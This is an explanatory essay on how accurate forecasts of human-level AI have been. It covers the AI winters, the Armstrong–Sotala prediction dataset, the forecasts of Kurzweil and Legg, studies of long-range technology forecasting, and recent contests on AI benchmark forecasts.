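Periods when funding and interest collapse are known as AI winters. In the first, funding fell through several separate cuts. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that no machine could translate general scientific text or would soon be able to, and the US government cancelled its funding for translation research. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a critical report that led the British government to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The US defence research agency DARPA cut its spending at about the same time. Historians disagree about how severe this winter was, and one of them, the AI researcher Nils Nilsson, says a boom began in 1975. But the histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the mid-1970s most researchers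 knew human-level AI would be very hard.

Funding returned in the 1980s for expert systems, programs that apply rules collected from human specialists. One configured computer orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Senior researchers had already introduced the term "AI winter" at a panel in 1984 to warn colleagues what would happen if they promised too much. The second winter began a few years later, when companies found expert systems expensive to maintain and stopped buying the specialised computers that ran them.

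This second collapse is poor evidence about AGI forecasts. The excitement of the 1980s was mostly about useful narrow products, and the forecasts Muehlhauser examined include only three individual predictions of human-level AI made between 1971 and 1992. All three extrapolated computing power and had little to do with expert systems.

### Always twenty years away?

The common joke that human-level AI is always twenty years away can be checked against past predictions. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter searched the literature on behalf of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, analysed the 95 that included a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster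 gave a range, and the year by which the forecaster thought human-level AI was 50% likely if they gave one.

Of the 62 predictions classed as expert, 21 (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 classed as non-expert (39%). This supports only a weak version of the joke, since about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that window. The dates also varied widely, and gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Armstrong and Sotala found no sign that experts knew more than anyone else.

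They had expected experts to do badly. People develop good judgement at tasks they repeat often and get quick feedback on, such as forecasting tomorrow's weather, and nobody who predicts AGI has that practice or feedback. AGI may also need new insights, and their timing is harder to predict than the length of a large but familiar job. Mathematicians, for example, rarely try to say when someone will solve a famous problem.

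Armstrong and Sotala used 55 predictions to test another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. Only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

### Errors in the study

The comparison of experts with non-experts was a mistake, as AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains. The spreadsheet had no column for whether a forecaster was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column that recorded how people reached their predictions, in which "expert authority" meant relying on expert judgement without giving further reasons. Good, Ray Kurzweil and three others therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agree that this was an error, and Armstrong regrouped the predictions by the forecaster's field:

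| Forecasters | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although Armstrong calls the data "incredibly sparse". The table can't show which group is right. People who think AGI is close are more likely to make a career of researching it, so AGI researchers' optimism may have led them to become experts, rather than resulting from their expertise.

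AI Impacts also cleaned the data, as its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes. It removed duplicates, survey results and repeated predictions by the same person, and added some missing predictions, for a total of 65. The median for the whole set was 30 years until AI, and all six predictions from before 1980 were shorter than that. If early forecasters had been no more optimistic than later ones, the chance of all six falling below the median would have been (1/2)⁶, or about 1.6%. Predictions from before and after 2000 had similar distributions.

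Armstrong and Sotala also noticed that the 15 predictions already proved wrong looked much like the others, and suggested that recent ones might share their flaws. This doesn't follow, because predictions with short timelines fail first. Suppose thirty people make predictions in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and each time ten expect human-level AI within ten years, ten within twenty and ten within thirty. By the end of 2010, sixty predictions have failed. Half of these are ten-year predictions, compared with a third of all predictions, even though the mix of predictions was the same each time. So if failed predictions resemble the whole set, older and newer predictions probably differ in some way, according to the AI Impacts analysis.

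The sample is narrow. Muehlhauser found that 46 of the 65 predictions came from three sources: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s, and 23 from one series of interviews in 2011 and 2012. One of those futurists, Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founded the institute that commissioned the search. The sample may also miss people who expect AI after 2050, because they may never mention it (AI Impacts, 2015). Surveys, which also ask people who would not have volunteered a date, gave dates roughly a decade later than public statements by similar people.

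### Kurzweil's 2029 and Legg's 2028

The inventor Ray Kurzweil's forecast that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029 is nearing its deadline. He dates the forecast to his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and based the year largely on the growth of computing power. He regards passing a demanding version of the test as a sign of human-level intelligence.

Armstrong and Sotala use this forecast as an example of one that people can already check, though the result depends on which Turing test is used. Turing predicted in 1950 that by about 2000 computers would fool an average questioner at least 30% of the time after five minutes. In 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that people in five-minute conversations picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, so Turing's forecast came true at most about 25 years late. Kurzweil has until the end of 2029 to win a 2002 bet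 with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, which uses a much harder test in which each judge questions the computer for two hours.

Shane Legg published a forecast for human-level AI in December 2009, shortly before co-founding DeepMind, and says he had held roughly the same view since 1999. In his blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he gave about 2025 as the most likely year, 2028 as the average, and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. People who quote 2028 as his date usually leave out the range.

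Legg later described the forecast as a lognormal curve, which has a longer tail on the late side. For such a curve, the median follows from the most likely value (the mode) and the average (the mean). Counting from the start of 2010, these are 15 and 18 years:

$$\text{median}=\sqrt[3]{\text{mode}\times\text{mean}^2}=\sqrt[3]{15\times 18^2}\approx 16.9\text{ years}$$

This puts the median at about the end of 2026, so Legg saw a roughly even chance that human-level AI would exist by now. If it doesn't, that would not be very surprising under his forecast, which puts most of the remaining probability in the next ten years.

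His intermediate predictions were a little too early. Al Fin's *Another Prediction for Human-Level AI* (2009) reports that he expected computers performing 10¹⁸ operations per second to be commonplace by 2020, but the first officially ranked one did not appear until 2022. In 2011 he also predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, meaning one system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language. DeepMind's Gato came out in 2022 and could caption images, chat and control a robot arm, but it could not hear.

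Whether the 2028 prediction proves right may depend on the definition of AGI. Legg now distinguishes the "minimal AGI" of his recent forecasts from full AGI, which would also be capable of exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*, he expects full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI.

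### Does past failure make a new forecast less likely?

The early failures give good reason to distrust dates based on an expert's intuition. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2014) used the same collection of predictions in a follow-up, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, and concluded that experts are generally overconfident and that models do better than expert judgement. Models can also be wrong, as the growth rates in Cotra's model were.

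It is harder to say what the failed predictions imply about AGI itself, because until AGI exists, every predicted arrival date that has passed must have been wrong, whether AGI is one year away or two hundred.

Always saying "twenty years" is not necessarily foolish either. If AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year, the median wait is always 20 years, however long people have already waited. But someone who held this view in 1956 would have given only a 12.5% chance of reaching 2016 without AGI, because that takes three 20-year periods in a row. Such a long wait should have made them doubt the 3.4%. A simple rule for how much to doubt it is:

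$$P(\text{AGI next year})=\frac{1}{1/p+n}$$

Here *p* is the chance a forecaster gave for the first year and *n* is the number of years since then without AGI. After 70 years, a forecaster who began at 1 in 20 should lower the estimate to 1 in 90, while one who began at 1 in 300 should lower it only to 1 in 370. The years without AGI are therefore strong evidence against optimism like Simon's, but very weak evidence against the view that AGI was always unlikely in any given year. Davidson used rules of this type in a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy and estimated about an 8% chance of AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%. The method deliberately ignores how capable AI systems have become, so its estimates are a starting point that forecasters need to adjust for that progress.

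False alarms affect how much a new alarm should change anyone's mind:

$$\text{odds after the alarm}=\text{odds before}\times\frac{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{AGI is near})}{P(\text{alarm}\mid\text{AGI is not near})}$$

If experts would raise the alarm equally often in either case, the fraction is 1 and an alarm doesn't change the odds, so it gives no reason to think AGI is further away. The record suggests that the fraction is above 1, because researchers did not raise the alarm constantly. After about 1973, few experts talked about human-level AI as a medium-term possibility.

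The evidence behind predictions of human-level AI has also changed. In 1961 Minsky doubted, but did not rule out, that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas. A 2015 smartphone was 2.9 million times faster than that computer. Minsky had almost no working AI to extrapolate from. Forecasters in 2026 can measure the length of the tasks AI can complete and how much it speeds up research. Minsky's mistake is not evidence that they are misreading those measurements, though they may be.

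## How accurate have long-range forecasts of other technologies been?

Old predictions of human-level AI are a weak test of forecasters, because there are fewer than a hundred and none has come true yet. Forecasts of other technologies offer a larger sample that includes successes. Researchers have checked well over a thousand, and the share of long-range forecasts they count as right ranges from 14% to 76%. Much of that spread comes from differences in how they chose and scored the forecasts.

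### Kahn and Wiener's list for the year 2000

In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight people from industry and universities rate each forecast on a five-point scale. About 45% of the forecasts counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "Okay", the second-best grade.

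About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were right, compared with half or fewer in each of the other eight fields. The forecasts the judges rated highest included widespread business use of computers and satellite broadcasts direct to people's homes. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation, one lasting hours or days and the other months or years. Another was about using nuclear explosives for mining and excavation.

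Albright's explanation is that computers were already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967. This made new uses possible and let more people contribute improvements, which kept the trend going.

Other fields had trends too. The economist John Kay points out that someone in 1966 who projected the historical pace of progress in materials, transport and drugs would have expected far more than happened. Airliner speeds, for example, had risen for decades and then stopped rising. Only electronics would have exceeded the projection. Computing looks like the obvious trend to extrapolate partly because it was the one that lasted.

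### How confident were Kahn and Wiener?

Whether 45% is a good score depends on how confident the forecasters were. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, accepts Albright's grading and argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. Kahn and Wiener wrote that a responsible person could argue for a "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates.

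That sentence could mean that Kahn and Wiener expected 90–95% of the innovations to happen, or only that they agreed most had a great likelihood, which could be something like 65–90% each. Muehlhauser favours the first reading because the book also lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener described as even-money bets, give or take a factor of five. That range runs from odds of 1:5 to 5:1, or probabilities of 17% to 83%. If everything on the second list was less likely than everything on the first, each of the original 100 must have had a chance above 83%.

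Suppose they gave every forecast a 92% chance. With 45% of them right, their Brier score would be:

$$0.45\times(0.92-1)^2+0.55\times(0.92-0)^2\approx 0.47$$

Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25, and lower is better. Even at 83% each, they would have scored about 0.39.

Kahn and Wiener said their book was not an attempt to predict any particular aspect of the future, though Muehlhauser finds hundreds of statements in it that read most naturally as predictions. The grading is rough, because the judges disagreed widely about how many of the innovations had happened, and because some forecasts, such as one about "new techniques for keeping physically fit", are too vague to grade reliably.

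### Scoring the date as well as the event

Albright's judges asked whether something had happened by 2000. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, also asked whether it happened when the forecaster said it would. They counted a forecast as successful if its date was off by no more than 30% of the forecast's horizon, the time between making the forecast and the predicted date. A forecast made in 1990 that a technology would appear in 2000 succeeds if the technology appeared between 1997 and 2003.

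*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that, by this standard, forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded 38–39% of the time, and forecasts of eleven years or more only 14% of the time. The longer forecasts did worse even though the rule gives them more room for error.

Fye and colleagues tested nine characteristics of forecasts and found that only the time horizon and the forecasting method had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were the most accurate overall and were better than experts at predicting when something would happen. But the events that experts predicted were the most likely to have happened eventually. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late, so just adding a few years to a typical technology forecast doesn't improve it.

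New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026) reports that Fye and co-authors studied 310 forecasts. Carie Mullins, one of those co-authors, extended the work to 1,055 forecasts in 2012 and again found that short-range forecasts and forecasts based on numerical trends were the most accurate.

### A third study with a different answer

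Open Philanthropy then paid for a study of only long-range forecasts. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) collected 761 forecasts from 16 reports, including NASA studies, UN projections and *The Year 2000*, and could check 435 of them. The subjects included population, energy and the economy as well as technology. Under the same timing rule as before, 35% of the forecasts succeeded.

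| Method | Successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Extending a numerical trend | 38 of 80 | 48% |
| Describing a trend without numbers | 15 of 37 | 41% |
| Models | 41 of 109 | 38% |
| Scenarios and gaming | 40 of 133 | 30% |
| Asking experts | 10 of 61 | 16% |

(Two methods with fewer than ten forecasts each are missing from the table.)

The apparent advantage of trends over experts in these figures depends heavily on a few reports. All but one of the 61 forecasts in the last row come from a single RAND report of 1964. Half of the 38 successes in the first row come from a single NASA report on space, which got 19 of its 28 forecasts right. Without that report, the success rate for numerical trends falls to about 37%, no better than the rate for models. The gap between the best and worst methods in the table could therefore reflect the quality of these two reports rather than the methods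 they used.

Mullins also found that accuracy did not decline with longer time horizons. Forecasts of exactly ten years succeeded 34% of the time, those of 11 to 20 years 33%, and those of more than 20 years 36%. The timing rule probably hides some decline in accuracy, because it allows an error of three years on a ten-year forecast and nine years on a thirty-year one.

Long-range technology forecasts succeeded 37% of the time in Mullins's sample and 14% of the time in Fye's earlier one. Both studies used the rule, so it can't explain the gap. One likely reason is that Open Philanthropy chose the reports in Mullins's sample partly for their analytical rigour. If so, 37% is the success rate for careful long-range forecasts, and 14% is closer to the rate for those a reader would ordinarily come across.

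### The Delphi method

The RAND report that did so badly was an early use of the Delphi method, which RAND had developed to get better forecasts out of groups of experts. In an ordinary meeting, a forceful person can dominate and others may go along with the group. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) describes how Delphi tries to prevent this:

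1. Each expert answers a questionnaire separately and gives reasons.
2. The organisers summarise the answers and arguments without naming anyone.
3. The experts read the summary and may change their answers.
4. The process repeats until the answers settle or a set number of rounds is over. The group's forecast is the median.

The main worry is that the experts converge without learning anything. Suppose their first answers for a new technology run from 1975 to 2020, with a median of 1990. After reading the summary, those at the extremes feel exposed and move to 1980 and 2000. The median has not changed and nobody has new evidence, but the range has shrunk from 45 years to 20, so the group looks much surer. AI Impacts avoids this problem by asking its respondents only once and not showing them anyone else's answers, but this also means they miss whatever they might learn from each other's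 arguments.

The forecasts RAND's experts made in 1964 were vague as well as wrong. For example, they predicted that soldiers would have a lightweight rocket-type weapon by 1984, although the bazooka had been in use since 1942, so the people checking the forecasts for Mullins had to guess what the experts could have meant.

Other Delphi studies have done better under easier rules. In 1981, a panel considered 18 possible developments in American mental health care and predicted that nine would happen and nine would not. Thirty years later, Rick Parente and Janet Anderson-Parente found that 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) were right. Coin tosses would do that well about 5% of the time, so the result is probably not luck, but 18 predictions in one field is a very small sample.

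Japan has run national Delphi surveys about every five years since 1971, in which thousands of specialists predict when hundreds of developments will happen. A fair score would therefore depend on when each development happened as well as whether it did.

### Military technology in 2020

Kott and Perconti, both senior scientists at the US Army Research Laboratory, report the highest accuracy of all. They collected 81 forecasts about ground warfare in 2020 from five works published between 1991 and 2000, one of them a novel. Ten Army scientists graded the forecasts and gave partial credit when a technology did only some of what the author expected. The average score was 0.76.

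Accuracy varied by field, much as Albright found. Forecasts about sensing, communication, command and cyber warfare averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, vehicles and protection averaged 0.65. The difference was statistically significant, though Kott and Perconti don't know what causes it.

Kott and Perconti scored the forecasts generously. They counted a technology as available if anyone in a technologically advanced country had built and tested a complete system, even if no army used it. The technology could have appeared at any time before 2020, so forecasters were not penalized for predicting it twenty years too late. Kott and Perconti also dropped vague forecasts. But they removed caveats from the rest. If an author had written that a weapon was possible if research went well, they graded the claim that it would exist, which could make a careful forecaster look wrong.

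Some forecasts on the list contradict each other. One author expected an electromagnetic gun on an aircraft and another expected none on any air or ground platform, so one of them was bound to be right regardless of how much either knew about the technology.

A more serious limitation, according to Kott and Perconti, is that they graded the predictions forecasters made but did not count the important technologies the forecasters missed. A forecaster who correctly predicted ten minor gadgets but missed the decisive weapon would score 100%. The other studies of this kind have the same gap, so none of them measures how often forecasters miss a major technology.

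### Why the scores differ so much

| Study | Long-range forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fye and colleagues | Technology, 11 or more years ahead | Happened within 30% of the horizon | 14% |
| Mullins | Technology, population, economy and others, 10 or more years ahead | The same | 35% |
| Albright | 100 innovations, 33 years ahead | Happened by 2000, according to eight judges | 45% |
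| Parente and Anderson-Parente | 18 developments in mental health care, 30 years ahead | Correct about whether it would happen | 72% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, 20–29 years ahead | Existed somewhere by 2020, with partial credit | 76% (average score) |

The two lowest scores come from the studies that counted a forecast as correct only if its date was roughly right. The others counted a forecast as correct if it was right about whether something would happen by a deadline. This fits Fye and colleagues' finding that experts often predicted events that did happen but got the timing wrong.

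### American energy use in 2000

Some long-range forecasts have failed despite good data. The US government has measured energy use carefully for decades, and many forecasts from the 1960s and 1970s ran to 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) compared dozens of these forecasts with actual energy use, and nearly all were too high.

Before the oil embargo of 1973, energy use and economic output had risen together for decades. The last official forecast before the embargo extended that pattern, with growth of 3.6% a year, and arrived at 201 exajoules for 2000. Actual use was 103. If the forecast started from 1972, growth of about 1.15% a year would have given the right answer, and compounding did the rest:

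$$\left(\frac{1.036}{1.0115}\right)^{28}\approx 1.95$$

An error of about two and a half percentage points a year was enough to make the forecast nearly twice too high.

Forecasters who wrote after the embargo also did badly, so the embargo alone doesn't excuse the errors. A revised official forecast in 1975 was still 172 exajoules. In 1979, the economists Edward Hudson and Dale Jorgenson used a much more elaborate model and predicted 168. They were about right on oil and electricity prices but misjudged how people would respond. Americans found many more ways to save energy than past behaviour suggested.

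Another forecaster projected that the share of energy used to generate electricity would keep rising by 2.6% a year and reach 50% by 2000. The actual share was 33%. At the projected rate, the share would have passed 100% after another 27 years, but the forecaster did not discuss when growth would have to slow. Planners in California did better in the 1970s by considering limits to growth. They noticed that nearly every home in the Sacramento valley already had air conditioning, and correctly expected demand for electricity to grow more slowly.

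A forecast can also pass an early test by luck. A 1963 study by the research institute Resources for the Future was almost exactly right about US energy use in 1980, because slower growth than forecast after the 1973 oil embargo offset faster growth before it. The study's middle projection for 2000 was 141 exajoules, which was 37% too high.

The physicist Amory Lovins came very close to the right total for energy use in 2000 with a scenario meant to show that a low-energy future was possible. But he had energy use falling in 2000, when it was rising, and he expected no nuclear power and far more renewable energy than there was.

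Greater complexity did not help. Craig and colleagues describe an international energy study that took years and cost millions of dollars. Will Keepin, a visiting scholar, reproduced its results almost exactly with a hand calculator and a few of its starting assumptions. titotal similarly complained that the choice of curve in the *AI 2027* model largely determined the predicted date before the simulations began.

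### Why this record teaches less than it seems to

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) says he spent some time looking for a good study of long-range forecasting and did not find one. He blames this on the old forecasts as much as on the studies.

Many forecasts are too vague to grade. In 1964, experts predicted that automation would advance by 2000 from menial robots to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Muehlhauser asks whether a machine that did well on IQ tests and nothing else would count. Another 1964 forecast, of "reliable" weather forecasts by 1988, gives no required level of accuracy. Forecasts that give a number and a date are easier to check. In 1972, someone predicted that carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. It reached that level about five years late, which counts as a success under the 30% rule. A 1980 forecast put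 world population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, and the real figure was about 6.1 billion.

Forecasters also rarely gave probabilities, so nobody can check their calibration. Muehlhauser could estimate Kahn and Wiener's confidence only by piecing together two remarks in their book.

A third problem is that nobody knows how hard the questions were. One forecast in Mullins's sample, that most of the world's people would still live in Asia in 2000, was easy to make. To judge skill, researchers would need to know how well an ordinary educated person, or a simple extrapolation of the existing trend, would have done on the same questions. Fye and Mullins both compared their forecasters with a random guess, but Muehlhauser does not find the way they defined one convincing.

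Finally, most forecasters had little reason to care about being right. Muehlhauser found no sign that the sponsors of even the most prominent studies ever checked the results. In *How Accurate Are Your Forecasts?* (2009), the futurist Andy Hines explains that clients act on a forecast when they receive it, so whether it proves right decades later hardly matters to them.

Hines graded 107 forecasts for 2025 that his team had published in 1997, and his grades show how lenient forecasters can be when they mark their own work. He marked the forecast that rich countries would use a third less energy per person than in 1990 as "on track", even though he wrote that this would not happen on present trends. He gave the same grade to universal online voting in all advanced nations, which most of them still do not have. Hines later put his team's accuracy at about 67% and noted that Ray Kurzweil claimed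 78% for his own predictions. By contrast, Albright's independent judges passed only 45% of Kahn and Wiener's forecasts.

Muehlhauser's employer, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has since begun to build a better record. By March 2022 it had made 2,850 forecasts with probabilities. The 1,345 that were ready to score had a Brier score of 0.217, somewhat better than the 0.250 for always answering 50%. But only 13% of its forecasts were about events four or more years ahead, so the results provide little evidence yet about long-range forecasting.

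### Tetlock's forecasts of up to 25 years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems. Starting in the 1980s, he asked specialists in politics and economics precise questions, recorded their probabilities and planned from the start to score them. Almost all the forecasts he could score by 2005, when he published the main results, looked five years ahead or less. Experts had trouble beating well-informed outsiders, or simple rules based on past rates, on questions such as whether a leader would lose power or growth would speed up. Their accuracy also declined as they forecast further ahead, though Muehlhauser thinks people exaggerate the decline. Tetlock wrote that there was no evidence anyone could predict politics or economics "beyond the excruciatingly obvious" ten years out.

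*Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of a small set of 25-year forecasts that came due in 2022. In 1988 and 1997, forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997, they also estimated the chance that national borders would change over the same periods.

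Accuracy here is the chance that a forecaster gave a higher probability to a case where the event happened than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On which countries would acquire nuclear weapons within 25 years, specialists scored 0.97 and generalists 0.89, according to the team's follow-up, *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*. Borders were harder to forecast, with all scores at least 0.75 and the best, for five-year forecasts, about 0.86. Specialists had no advantage on borders, and accuracy fell faster than it did for nuclear weapons as forecasts looked further ahead.

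*Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes* (2023), a commentary on these results, suggests that nuclear weapons are a technical subject and that outsiders who follow the news will miss important facts about them. Building a bomb also takes a country years of visible work, while a border can move after a sudden political collapse.

These scores are very high, but Tetlock and colleagues chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters "a sporting chance". Ranking Pakistan above Iceland, for example, took no special insight. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that their samples were small, their probability scale was flawed and their forecasters had to hurry.

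The results are about ranking, so they don't show that anyone could predict when an event would happen. A forecaster who put North Korea near the top of the list would score well without any idea whether it would test a bomb in 2000 or 2020. AGI is a single event with nothing to rank it against, and people ask when it will arrive, which these scores don't measure.

Tetlock and colleagues also looked at whether forecasters let risk build up properly over time. If an event has a constant chance *f* of happening each year, its chance of happening within *T* years is:

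$$P = 1-(1-f)^{T}$$

An event with a 2% chance of happening each year has about a 10% chance of happening within five years and a 40% chance within 25. Many people underestimate how quickly the risk builds up, and might say 10% for five years and 15% for 25. Somebody making the same mistake about AGI might give it a 2% chance every year and a 15% chance within 25 years, which are incompatible forecasts.

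### What carries over to AGI

The evidence best supports forecasting measured quantities that have grown steadily for a long time. Computing is the best example, and three of the studies found that forecasts about information technology did better than others. This supports using the trends in METR's time horizons and in computing power to forecast those same quantities a few years ahead, but it doesn't guarantee that either trend will last. METR's measurements go back only to 2019, and energy use had followed economic output for much longer before that pattern broke. The Californian planners' approach seems the best one to copy. For AI, that means asking what would run short first, such as electricity, chips or money.

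Turning a trend into a date for AGI also requires judging what level amounts to AGI, and the record of past forecasts gives much less support for that step. Forecasters in the 1960s correctly predicted that computers would become cheap and common, but some of their contemporaries were confidently wrong about when computers would match people. Kahn and Wiener's worst forecasts were also for things nobody had ever done, such as putting people into hibernation. These examples suggest that first-of-a-kind events are harder to forecast than improvements to existing technology, though no study has compared forecasters' scores on the two. This agrees with the broader finding that experts are better at predicting whether something will happen than when it will happen.

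Forecasts of what AGI would do to society deserve the least trust. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) compared predictions that Americans made in those years with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about the technology itself. Technical experts did barely better than anyone else. Mullins found that economic forecasts were the least accurate of six kinds, with 18% right. An AI researcher who is right about when AGI will arrive may therefore be no better than other people at predicting its effects on jobs or growth.

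## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been since 2020?

Since 2020, most forecasters have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks, the standard sets of problems that researchers use to compare models. They were furthest off in mathematics. Their forecasts of AI's effects outside the laboratory have a more mixed record. Both kinds of forecast are more direct evidence of how reliable today's AGI forecasters are than old predictions about energy or hibernation, because many of the same people made them and often gave probabilities. Sarma and colleagues recommend gathering more such evidence through frequent forecasting tournaments about milestones 6 to 24 months away.

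### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 people forecast dangers from AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. Williams, writing with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. (Another of the institute's posts mistakenly swaps these numbers.) The participants discussed the questions in teams and tried to persuade each other. They last updated their forecasts on 31 October, a month before the release of ChatGPT.

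One question asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, gives the median answers:

| Group | Number answering | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 27–32 | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% |
| All experts | 12–15 | 3% | 45.5% | 85% |
| AI experts only | 5 | 9% | 46% | 87% |

Few of the 169 people answered this question, and the median of five AI experts is just one person's answer. Bostrom would be 127 in 2100, so people who gave high figures for that year were presumably thinking about AGI rather than his opinion.

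The forecasters' other answers were not entirely consistent. In a survey after the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a single year by 2070, but only a 3% chance that it would do so by 2100. The same 78 people answered both questions, and anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. The survey offered no reward for accuracy, and the forecasters may have answered it quickly.

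### How the institute scored the tournament

The institute later scored the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* lists the probability that each group had given to what actually happened on four measures of AI progress:

| Outcome | AI experts | Superforecasters |
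|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exams, up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters were much further off. Yet across all 38 questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups in the tournament was 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

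Experts in AI and in climate were more optimistic about their own field's technology than superforecasters were, which made the experts' forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 320,000 tonnes and experts 600,000.

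On average, members of neither group did better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Assuming no change would have done very badly on MATH, so the overall score is a poor measure of skill at forecasting AI. Taking the median of the whole group improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but still did not beat extending the trend.

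### Steinhardt's benchmark contest

A contest organised by Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley computer scientist whose research group had created the MATH benchmark, gave the first clear sign that forecasters were underestimating language models. In August 2021 he commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a website that pays people for accurate predictions. At the time, the best model scored 6.9% on MATH. The forecasters predicted that the best score would reach 12.7% by 30 June 2022, but it reached 50.3%.

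Steinhardt (2022) reports in *AI forecasting one year in* that MMLU scores also rose much faster than expected, reaching about 68% when the forecast was 57%. Progress was somewhat faster than forecast on recognising actions in videos, and somewhat slower on a fourth benchmark, which measures whether AI can still recognise images altered to fool it.

The 50.3% score was published on the day the question closed. Until then the record was around 7%, so if the researchers had published a day later, the forecasters would have been too optimistic about 2022 and would have had a huge jump to explain in 2023. A single date is a poor test when progress comes in jumps, but other evidence suggests that progress really was faster than forecasters expected. Steinhardt had also paid about $2,500 for a forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record. AI's 2022 score was around the 75th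 percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

Forecasters did better the next year. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) reports June 2023 results of 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Steinhardt had made his own forecasts this time, and the results fell at his 41st and 66th percentiles, close to the middle of what he expected. The Metaculus community did slightly better. The Hypermind forecasts for MMLU were again far too low.

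Steinhardt ranked the XPT's AI experts below Metaculus and himself, and its superforecasters below the experts. His ranking was provisional because the XPT had asked about 2024, but the institute's scoring later put the two XPT groups in the same order. The superforecasters did poorly partly because they had missed recent news. In the first stage of the tournament, they were 95% sure that the MATH score in 2024 would be no higher than 55%, apparently without knowing that AI had just reached 50%. One participant in both contests, however, said he had declined to answer the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months before the public did.

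### The Metaculus AI tournament

*Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023), however, examined forecasts on more varied questions and found no overall tendency to expect too much or too little. Open Philanthropy commissioned the 111 questions from Metaculus in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. The forecasters underestimated progress on benchmarks, but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the value of technology companies, though that could have been chance.

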